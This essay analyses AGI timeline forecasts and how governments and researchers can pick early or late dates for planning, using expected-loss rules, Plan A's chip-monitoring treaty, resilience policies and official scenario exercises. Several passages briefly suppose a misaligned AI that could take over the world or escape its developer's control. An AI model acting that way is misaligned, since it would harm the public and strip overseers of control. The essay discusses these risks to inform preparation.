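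Nobody knows how large such adjustments should be, because AGI hasn't arrived and there are no settled forecasts of it to learn from. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, which found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and predictions of a specific year as a weak one.

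The late end of the range depends most on judgment. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave separate forecasts for an Automated Coder, all starting from the same model and all assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
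| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% dates are five months apart, and their 90% dates are 40 years apart. A planner could take the earliest date from any of them with little effect on the plan, but the latest date would depend almost entirely on which forecaster the planner chose.

### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should stop debating whether timelines are short or long and adopt a wide distribution. His main example is Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines. At the time, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to sometime after 2050. He gave 28% to the current American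 presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that works only if such AI arrives then would probably fail.

Ord's own distribution is wider. It is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, 12 years away, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. A lognormal curve with the same interval would have its median 17 years away, so his distribution is more concentrated in the early years than a lognormal.

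Ord argues first that well-informed people from different fields have disagreed about timelines for years, even though nearly all of them have changed their minds as evidence came in. Anyone with a narrow range must think the people who disagree have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly. Second, many of those people have wide ranges themselves. In forecasts from 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had very different medians for the automation of remote work, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Ord thought it would be reasonable for a planner to mix the three by averaging their probabilities for each year. In the August forecasts above, for example, Kokotajlo gave 90% by April 2030 and Lifland just over 50%, so averaging the two gives about 70%.

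*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others, found that uncertainty within each expert's forecasts and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation. If that also holds for timelines, a forecaster who considers herself no more reliable than the others should double her variance to account for disagreement. Her range should then be √2, or about 1.4, times as wide as the one based on her own uncertainty alone.

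This assumes that the experts are dating the same event, although much of the spread comes from different definitions. Ord also treats the experts as roughly equal, whereas some groups whose forecasts Todd scored have recently predicted much slower progress than occurred. A planner could reasonably give those groups less weight for capabilities that a computer can test. However, Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated, and the true uncertainty could be greater than their disagreement suggests.

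### Whether late 2026 justifies a narrower range

By November 2026, the AI Futures Project had given a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo had given a 10% chance that nearly the same milestone would arrive by a date in 2027. If the new figures are right, Ord's distribution gave much too little probability to the early years.

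The late part is harder to rule out. Ord gave a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. Suppose, for illustration, that METR's findings about Anthropic were five times as likely if he was wrong and it will arrive within five years as they were if it will come later. Then

P(within five years) = (0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 56%

His median would fall from 12 years to just under five. But his 90% date would still be roughly half a century away, because the probabilities for the years after the fifth would all shrink by the same proportion. Evidence that fast progress is more likely moves the median a long way, but it doesn't help estimate how long the delay would be if something goes wrong.

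METR measured well-specified tasks at one company, but a late arrival would most likely come from something else, such as slow progress on messy work, a war or a deliberate slowdown. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google also suggest that messy work is an obstacle. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed that the case for shorter timelines had become stronger but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He noted that when progress accelerates, small differences in the acceleration can change the date dramatically.

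The evidence justified a much earlier median and, for an automated AI researcher, a narrower range. It gave little reason to bring the 90% date for a transformed world close to the present.

### What an expert panel expects

The expert panel's AGI forecast needs some arithmetic before anyone can use it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree AGI exists. The definition is demanding. AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and multiplying by 80% removes the assumption:

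| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is therefore around 2057, although the institute's heading gives 2050 without stating the condition. The overall probability does not reach 90% this century. The result is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

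The panel also assigned probabilities to how much AI will matter by 2040. On average, experts gave 35% to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture, and 11% to one like the rise of humans. Transformative AI, on the scale of the industrial revolution, would fall between electricity and agriculture. The panel's chance of it by 2040 is therefore between 35%, the total for impacts at least as large as agriculture's, and 70%, the total for those at least as large as electricity's. Even the lower figure is well above the 20% for AGI by 2039. Experts may think that AI can transform the world without meeting such a strict definition, though averages also tend to be higher than medians on questions like these.

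The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, months before METR's assessment. Like the forecasters Todd scored, the experts underestimated how fast time horizons would grow.

#### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

An earlier round of the survey shows how a report's wording can change what a figure means. The panel considered three scenarios for 2030: rapid, moderate and slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant but isn't transformative. The figures were 23% for rapid, 28% for slow and the remaining 49% for moderate. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the report first gave these as the probabilities of the scenarios. After criticism, the institute agreed to correct the wording.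 In the corrected version, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

A share of panelists is different from a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress would answer 23%, while giving no chance to a majority choosing it. Another expert could give the same answer because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and otherwise expect nobody to. The figures therefore can't serve as percentiles for a date, though they show that the panel expected opinion in 2030 to be divided.

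### How a range turns into a single year

The *AI 2027* scenario was close to an earliest plausible date for some of its authors. When it launched, co-author Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about an 80% chance of going more slowly.

Many readers took it as a prediction anyway. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment", although the same article said the scenario had presented AGI by then as plausible. When Kokotajlo's median moved to about 2030, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". He also reported that a White House adviser was annoyed at having been misled. But a median of 2030 allows a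 considerable chance that AGI arrives before the term ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance at 28%, according to Ord.

The title was partly to blame. In a discussion under his *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky said it sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. Kokotajlo replied that a survey had helped choose it, and that in hindsight only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. A co-author pointed out that the website clearly presented 2027 as a plausible year, not a confident prediction, but far more people see the title than read that explanation.

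Yudkowsky had started the discussion to ask about Open Philanthropy's position in 2020, which he believed had centered on Cotra's median of 30 years and had controlled its funding. One researcher who had worked at a group it funded agreed that a median of about 30 years was fair if the organization had to have a single belief. But he said that this left out a great deal of detail, since another of its reports implied much later dates and a third much earlier ones. Another participant said that many grants were aimed at shorter timelines, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those cases. Karnofsky wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. For him, a 10–50% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action.

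Yudkowsky didn't accept that admitting a 10% chance excused the organization. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of the ship going down within a week. The replies are decent evidence that the median didn't determine the grants, although they are recollections, some from people defending their own decisions. They don't address his complaint about the public effect, because outsiders who heard "30 years" couldn't know that the funder was acting on the early part of the range.

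### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can help make itself true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of chip improvement. Chipmakers turned it into a shared schedule, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that fell behind it expected to lose to its competitors. Early dates for AGI can likewise bring AGI forward by attracting money and talent. Marcus complained that *AI 2027* was practically marketing material for AI companies. Some people have kept short timelines private for a similar reason. One commenter in Yudkowsky's discussion recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked for confidentiality, because they feared that others would conclude AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous.

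A forecast can also prompt people to prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in the same article as their November 2026 forecast. If governments agree, 2027 could pass without an automated AI researcher. That wouldn't make the forecast wrong, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown. It's therefore important for forecasters to say in advance what would count as a slowdown, since otherwise they could blame any missed date on some policy.

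### Uncertainty also makes early arrival more likely

Officials who hear that experts disagree may conclude that they are free to plan for a late date. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also find it credible that it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since the uncertainty will probably last until only hasty measures are possible.

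The arithmetic also goes against the mayor. Keep Ord's median of 12 years and widen a lognormal distribution around it:

| 80% interval | Chance of arrival within three years |
| --- | --- |
| 6 to 24 years | 0.5% |
| 3 to 48 years | 10% |
| 1.5 to 96 years | 20% |

The less a planner knows about when transformative AI will arrive, the more seriously she has to take both early and late dates. Someone who says "nobody knows" and then assumes 2050 is claiming to be confident that it won't arrive in the next ten years.

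### A model statement

Ord observes that most people hear a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. A forecaster can make this misreading harder by stating the probabilities on both sides. With the numbers from the beginning of this section, and the example of disruption used earlier for conditional bounds, a complete statement would be:

> As of December 2026, we give a 10% chance that an AI system better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist, at least inside the company that built it, by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2031 and a 90% chance by the end of 2051. These estimates assume no major war and no deliberate slowdown. We think there is a 20% chance that at least one of those will happen, and allowing for that lowers the 90% to 78%.

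If a newspaper has room for only one line, "it could come next year, or take more than 25 years" is more accurate than "experts predict 2031".

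## Choosing the bound a policy should rest on

A planner who has a range of dates still has to decide which one to be ready by. The choice depends on how the loss from each year of being ready too late, L, compares with the loss from each year of being ready too early, E. For a government laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, L is the yearly damage from dangerous systems that nobody has tested, and E is the yearly cost of running the laboratory before there is anything dangerous to find.

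Now let p be the chance that transformative AI has arrived by the planned date. Getting ready a year sooner saves L if it has arrived and wastes E if it hasn't, so it is worth doing as long as p × L is larger than (1 − p) × E. The two are equal when

p = E / (E + L)

and the best date to be ready is the one by which arrival has that probability. Shopkeepers can use the same formula to decide how many newspapers to stock.

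If the two mistakes are equally harmful, p is one half and the planner should use the median. If being late is nine times as harmful as being early, p is 10% and the planner should use the earliest plausible date, as defined in the last section. If being early is nine times as harmful, p is 90% and the planner should use the latest plausible date. A health ministry that plans to stop training surgeons once robots can operate should use the latest date, because closing the medical schools ten years too soon would be far worse than training some unneeded surgeons. The same government can therefore be right to use an early date for one policy and a late date for another.

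The planner then subtracts the lead time, which is how long the policy takes from its start until it is of use. Take the distributions that Kokotajlo and Ord gave earlier in 2026, which date slightly different events. For a policy that takes four years:

| Cost of a year late | Chance of arrival by the ready date | Kokotajlo: be ready / start | Ord: be ready / start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as a year early | 50% | 2030 / 2026 | 2038 / 2034 |
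| Nine times a year early | 10% | 2027 / 2023 | 2029 / 2025 |

The two forecasts' medians are eight years apart, but their 10% dates are only two years apart. When preparing too late is a worse mistake than preparing too early, a planner can often plan around the 10% dates without settling which median is right.

### When the starting date has passed

Both starting dates in the bottom row of the table have already passed. Under this rule, the expected cost keeps growing the further readiness slips past the best date, so a policy that has missed its ideal start should be made ready as early as is still possible, unless it would be worthless once AI had arrived.

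It is also a reason to look for something quicker. The model statement at the end of the last section gave a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2031. On the lognormal curve through those dates, a four-year project that starts now has a 43% chance of finishing too late, compared with 10% for a one-year measure. If the one-year measure gives half as much protection as the four-year project, then on average the measure alone would provide 45% of full protection when AI arrives, and the project alone 57%. Doing both would provide 74%.

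Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their April 2026 RAND report. They warn that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. They advise starting immediately and putting the fastest actions first.

The other option is to delay AI's arrival. In the same example, a two-year delay would cut the four-year project's chance of being late from 43% to 23%, the same reduction as shortening the project to two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a delay with no fixed end. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. A planner who counts on such an agreement also has to allow for the years needed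 to negotiate it.

### Where the rule breaks down

The formula assumes that each year a policy is late does the same harm. That is reasonable for unemployment insurance, where each year without it hurts more people, but wrong for a disaster that happens once and can't be undone, because a policy that comes a month too late is as bad as one that comes ten years too late.

Suppose such a disaster costs K and happens if AI arrives before the preparations are ready, and that keeping the preparations running costs E a year. Waiting another year saves E if AI doesn't arrive that year and loses K if it does. The planner should therefore be ready before the chance of arrival in the coming year, given that it hasn't happened yet, rises above roughly E/K. If K is 100 times E, that threshold is 1%. The model statement gives a 10% chance for 2027 alone, so the planner should have been ready already.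 In this case the decision depends on the chance of arrival in the next year and hardly on the median.

If the loss is infinite, as some people consider human extinction to be, the threshold is zero under both formulas, and the planner would have to be ready before any possible arrival date, whatever the cost. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that an appeal to catastrophic risks can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

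The rule also takes the dates as given, so it can't evaluate a policy whose purpose is to change them. And it helps decide when a policy should be ready, but not whether the policy is good. This second limitation is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise models, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that nobody can be sure whether some policies, such as limiting who may build powerful AI, would reduce the risk of a catastrophe or increase it. They also see no way to measure the harm of restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

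Their first objection weakens a timing decision less than it weakens an estimate of catastrophe. On Ord's distribution, treating lateness as nine times as bad as earliness, rather than four times, moves the best date only from 2031 to 2029. The objection about direction is much more serious, because a planner who doesn't know whether a restriction helps can't use any percentile to decide when to impose it.

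### RAND's case for and against planning early

Sarma and colleagues discuss the same two losses without putting numbers on them. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, governments may face dangerous systems without safeguards, failures in high-stakes uses and rushed regulation. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have spent money early on testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring. These investments would have been useful anyway, so E is small and the formula gives an early date.

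However, this only works for preparations that are useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues also describe early measures that do harm. Compliance costs can favor large companies over startups, and barriers to open models can concentrate power in a few developers. Badly designed limits can also stop people from using today's AI for defense. Some of the harm is invisible because nobody can count the innovations people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues think planners tend to underweight these harms because they are spread out and come later, whereas a failure to prepare would be obvious.

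They therefore advise sorting policies and not choosing one timeline for all of them:

| Policy | When to act | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and security | On the shorter of the plausible timelines, as soon as AI shows a dangerous ability | A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger before anyone sells it |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | Continuously, whatever the timeline | These take years to pay off, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
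| Jobs and wages | When effects on pay, productivity or employment appear | Governments can measure these effects and respond in proportion |

The safety row has the strongest support. Its measures have a high L and a low E. They have to work before a product is released, so the relevant date is when the capability arrives rather than when the economy changes. Officials also need time to arrange access to unreleased models and gain enough expertise to test them.

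Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait until workers are displaced before paying out more, but must build the means to do so beforehand. Retraining capacity, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and room in the budget for higher unemployment insurance all take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments need to plan that work around an early date for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that if AI automates many kinds of office work at once, retraining may fail because comparable new jobs may not appear.

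The middle row is harder to accept as it stands. Public money for AI research could bring transformative AI forward, leaving less time for the measures in the top row. A government can reasonably ignore this if it expects transformative AI in 2050 but not if it expects it in 2028, so at least part of innovation policy depends on the timeline.

### Triggers, and how much warning they give

A planner who adopts a late date for some policies needs to know when to abandon it. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising the assumptions behind long timelines if AI can either complete several-week software projects by itself or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

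Redwood Research's finding about large, easily checked software projects arguably meets the first trigger as Sarma and colleagues word it. The second seems close. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research tasks keeps rising as it did up to August 2026, it will go from 26% to about half by February 2027. That share counts tasks on which Claude does most of the work under supervision, which may not be what Sarma and colleagues mean by substantial automation. A planner should settle what the term means before the share reaches half.

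Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to structure a continuing assessment rather than have such triggers set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. They conclude that a threshold is hard to specify in advance, that people argue about its significance when AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

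Policy may have stayed the same because no one had promised to change it, so the same history could support the opposite conclusion. A reasonable compromise is to commit in advance to a review without deciding the response. For example, a government could name the official who must report on whether the old date still holds within 30 days of a trigger.

A trigger also has to come early enough. The warning it gives must be at least as long as

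time to notice + time to decide + lead time

Someone who doubts that AI will take off quickly might promise to support an international treaty once AI pushes economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%. Those thresholds are clear and hard to dispute, but by the time either appeared in the statistics, there might be no time left to negotiate. A threshold based on automating half of AI research should be reached sooner, but perhaps not soon enough. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. If half of AI research is automated only a year before superintelligence, a four-year program that starts then will finish three years too late.

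Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want AI companies to track how much of their research is done by AI, in a standard format that they could share. Companies may be reluctant to do this alone, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators' attention.

### Plan A, built on an early date

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed its forecasts with *AI 2040*, which sets out a proposal called Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and it arrives in 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development would take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

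Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, set out the plan's four principles from an interview with Kokotajlo:

1. *Buy time.* Governments prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, so that research continues at a pace closer to the past.
2. *Make research transparent.* Companies publish what they do in the data centers where they develop AI, though their customers' conversations stay private.
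3. *Spread AI widely.* Several companies in several countries catch up with the leader.
4. *Keep progress reversible.* If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the chips that the other has installed since it began.

Kokotajlo doesn't think a few months would be enough to make superintelligence safe. Some failures might stay hidden until it was too late, and developers might have to stop and redo their work several times. "Most things take more than three months," he said. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if people did all the research themselves, but plausibly long enough with help from trustworthy AI.

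The United States and China don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments would jointly control where new chips go. They would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centers, then move these chips to licensed sites where each side could audit the other. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware cost at single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center.

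Even Plan A's designers give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. If it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. The designers recommend it because they think the alternatives are worse.

#### If AI arrives sooner or later than 2030

In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 may allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. This is a convenient test for any program that rests on one bound, because applying it means considering what happens if the other bound is right.

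As written, Plan A's deal would come too late if AI could already replace human researchers in 2027. In the scenario, the 2028 presidential election is largely about AI, and the new government acts in 2029. The monitoring technology also might not be ready in time. On the model statement's curve, there is a 10–23% chance that AI that beats top experts arrives before technology that is one to two years away.

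The forecasters seem to have recognized this. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, they called for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterward. A pause by a few companies takes much less time to arrange than a treaty, so it makes sense as a quick measure once the starting date for the full plan has passed. Kokotajlo had already come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He also favors smaller steps, such as requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and at most 20% for research. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt thinks a partial version of the plan would still be worth having because verification and transparency would help a lot by themselves.

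If transformative AI is decades away, the drawbacks of Plan A are harder to justify. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the plan, but he thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon. He writes that anyone who disagrees about the timing should oppose the plan and say so plainly. A ban on intelligence explosions would do little harm if none were possible, and the monitoring hardware is cheap. But companies would still have to publish their research, two governments would control the supply of advanced chips, and slower progress would delay whatever good AI could do.

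An early agreement might also have collapsed by the time anyone needed it. Alexander thinks the parties should finish what they want to do within a decade or two. He points out that nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before breaking down, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country could eventually build a dangerous AI with the roughly 1.5% of chips it managed to hide, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms could also let someone train such an AI on an ordinary university's computers, where no inspector would find it. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if safety remains unsolved, but by Alexander's reasoning a very long pause probably wouldn't hold.

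Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises another danger, which is that computing power would keep growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while software progress stopped. If the deal then collapsed, AI could improve far faster than it would have without the deal. The fourth principle is meant to prevent this by giving each side the means to destroy the new chips, through switches that the rival controls or data centers in third countries, but the plan's fallback then depends on these measures, which are its least tested part.

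### Resilience, built on a late date

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades because adoption is slow. Narayanan summarized the work's policy advice on a slide as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups. The first strengthens institutions such as the free press and fair labor markets. The second builds the knowledge that defenders and officials need, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers and technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who want to use AI to find weaknesses in their own software. They call these three "no regret" policies, which should help whatever happens with AI. The fourth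 promotes competition, open models and a variety of regulators. It would help if AI is a normal technology, but they admit that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

For that reason they reject a simple compromise between the two views. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate economic power and create single points of failure. In the 2000s, for example, worms spread so widely partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Open models would spread economic power and reduce single points of failure, but they might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

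Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) applies the argument to current risks. Freely available programs have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have made good use of them. To guard against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker has used AI. Restrictions on AI companies would gain only a few months, because open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

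Gaining a few months matters little if the transition takes decades but much more if the critical period lasts a year, so this part of the argument relies on the late date it is supposed to support.

#### If the early date is right

The resilience program easily passes the second side of Mowshowitz's test, since almost everything in it is useful if AI takes a long time. The first side is harder because hospitals, schools and small utilities would have to improve their defenses, and legislatures would have to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done too little so far and that the American government doesn't have a reputation for competence at this kind of work. If the critical events happen in 2027, little of the program will be ready. The program also contains little that would stop an AI its own developer couldn't control.

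As a fallback, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue the competition and open-model policies cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. A government could reverse most of these policies, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Adopting these policies too early could therefore do large and permanent harm if superintelligence is near, which is a reason to put the irreversible parts last.

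| | Critical events in 2027 | Superintelligence around 2030 without a deal | Not for several decades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | The deal comes too late unless a quick pause comes first | The case it was designed for | High costs, and the deal may not last until anyone needs it |
| Resilience | Few defenses are ready, and little would stop an uncontrollable AI | Some defenses are ready, but open models can't be recalled | The case it was designed for |

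The two programs overlap more than their dates suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) found that the two camps largely agreed on near-term policy. Both dislike leaving AI in the hands of a few companies, and both want more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and technical expertise in government. These measures pass both sides of the test as far as their lead times allow, and a government can begin them without deciding who is right about the date.

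Technology for monitoring chips could be added to that list. Developing it would cost little compared with the industry's spending, and having it wouldn't oblige anyone to sign a treaty. E would be small even if the technology sat unused for ten years, while L would be very large if a government wanted an agreement in 2028 and had no way to verify one.

### How official bodies use scenarios

Governments and international organizations have generally not chosen a bound. They publish several scenarios and ask officials to check their policies against all of them.

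Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, did this in a working paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The paper doesn't represent the OECD's official view. Each scenario describes what AI can do in 2030:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Does a range of tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help |
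| Progress slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a month |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals by itself |

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and they gave no probabilities. But their evidence ended in October 2025, and the slowest scenario has AI staying at about its October 2025 level until 2030. METR's 2026 measurements already show clear progress beyond that level. AI could still stall, but it would now stall at a higher level, so officials who use the paper should raise the bottom of the range.

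The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers a similar range. According to a sentence quoted by the law firm Wiggin, progress before 2030 could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Hobbs and colleagues thank the Safety Report's writing team for its input, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it leaves the choice of a date to its readers.

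Britain's exercise is more closely connected to policymaking. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updated a set of scenarios that departments had already used to test their policies. Its five scenarios follow three trajectories of AI progress. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", it matches most people at most of these tasks, and in "Take-Off" it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Scenarios on the same trajectory can have very different consequences. For example, workers adapt in "Augmented Growth", while in "Transformation Economy" many lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad.

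The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so a department can add its own policy and see what changes. A labor ministry might find that its retraining program works in "Augmented Growth" but has far too few places in "Transformation Economy". This is similar to Mowshowitz's test, but with five cases instead of two.

The Government Office for Science didn't estimate how likely each of its five scenarios is. That is acceptable for contingency planning; Sarma and colleagues note that defense planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. But a department dividing its budget between preparing for "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" needs at least rough probabilities, or it may end up treating all five scenarios as equally likely. Only five months after the scenarios came out, the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about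 self-improving AI. Without probabilities, departments have no way to record how far such news should shift their attention.

All of these exercises also stop at 2030, so they can test whether a policy would hold up if transformative AI arrived early, but not whether it would still make sense if the arrival came in 2045. A department that wants to test a late arrival has to write its own scenario, with the treaties, budgets and chip prices of the 2040s.

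## Choosing the bound a research agenda should rest on

A government can have only one rule on how large a training run may be, but a research field can prepare for both early and late arrival of transformative AI by choosing a mix of projects. An individual researcher usually has to choose one project, because writing a five-year book, for example, means giving up five years of urgent work.

If each doubling of the number of people preparing for a scenario adds the same amount of useful research, the best mix gives each scenario researchers in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much research matters in that scenario. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. If research matters equally either way, 20 out of 100 researchers should prepare for arrival within five years. If it matters three times as much when AI comes early, the number rises to 43. Someone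 who is much better at slow work than at urgent work could reasonably be among the other 57, even if she expects AI soon.

### A one-year project against a five-year one

To compare projects, a researcher can estimate

value = payoff if in time × chance that AI arrives after the work matures × importance of the work in that case

Work matures when other people can use it, which may be long after the author finishes. Ord allows about five years for a book, including a year or more after publication for it to have an effect. On his forecast, a book has 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to arrive after those five years.

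A one-year project leaves four years for other work, so a five-year project should be compared with five one-year projects in a row. If each short project has a payoff of 1 and the long project has a payoff of 7.5, the long project is 1.5 times as productive per year. This example assumes, for now, that the work is equally important whenever AI arrives.

| | Ord's forecast | November 2026 forecast |
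| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of arrival within one year | 3% | 50% |
| Chance of arrival within five years | 20% | 85% |
| Value of a single one-year project | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Value of five one-year projects in a row | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Value of one five-year project | 6.0 | 1.1 |

The 50% is the middle of the range Lifland and colleagues gave for AI that beats top experts before 2028. The 3% and the 85% are illustrative assumptions. The long project is the better choice under Ord's forecast but not under the November forecast.

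The ranking of the two options depends on the late part of the forecast as well as the early part. If the chance of arrival in the first year stays at 50% and the rest of the five-year chance is spread evenly over the next four years, the two options are equal when the chance of arrival within five years is 75%. A researcher who accepts the 50% but sees only a 70% chance of arrival within five years should still choose the long project.

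The benefits are harder to estimate than the dates. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He made that guess before the November forecasts, which would make the fraction much lower.

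Even a one-year research agenda may be too long. Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Researchers who think this is likely should choose work that others can use within weeks.

### How much extra weight early arrival deserves

Research may matter more if transformative AI arrives early because fewer people will have had time to prepare. If it arrives late, other researchers can do much of the work in the meantime, perhaps with much better AI tools. Ord therefore recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify.

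The table shows how large this effect must be to change a decision. On Ord's forecast, the short projects are worth 4.0 in the cases where AI takes more than five years, and the long project is worth 6.0. The five short projects gain only 0.46 from the cases where AI comes sooner, so the work would have to matter more than four times as much in those cases to make up the difference of 2.0. That is possible for someone with a rare skill that an AI company needs now, but it is a lot to assume for a typical researcher.

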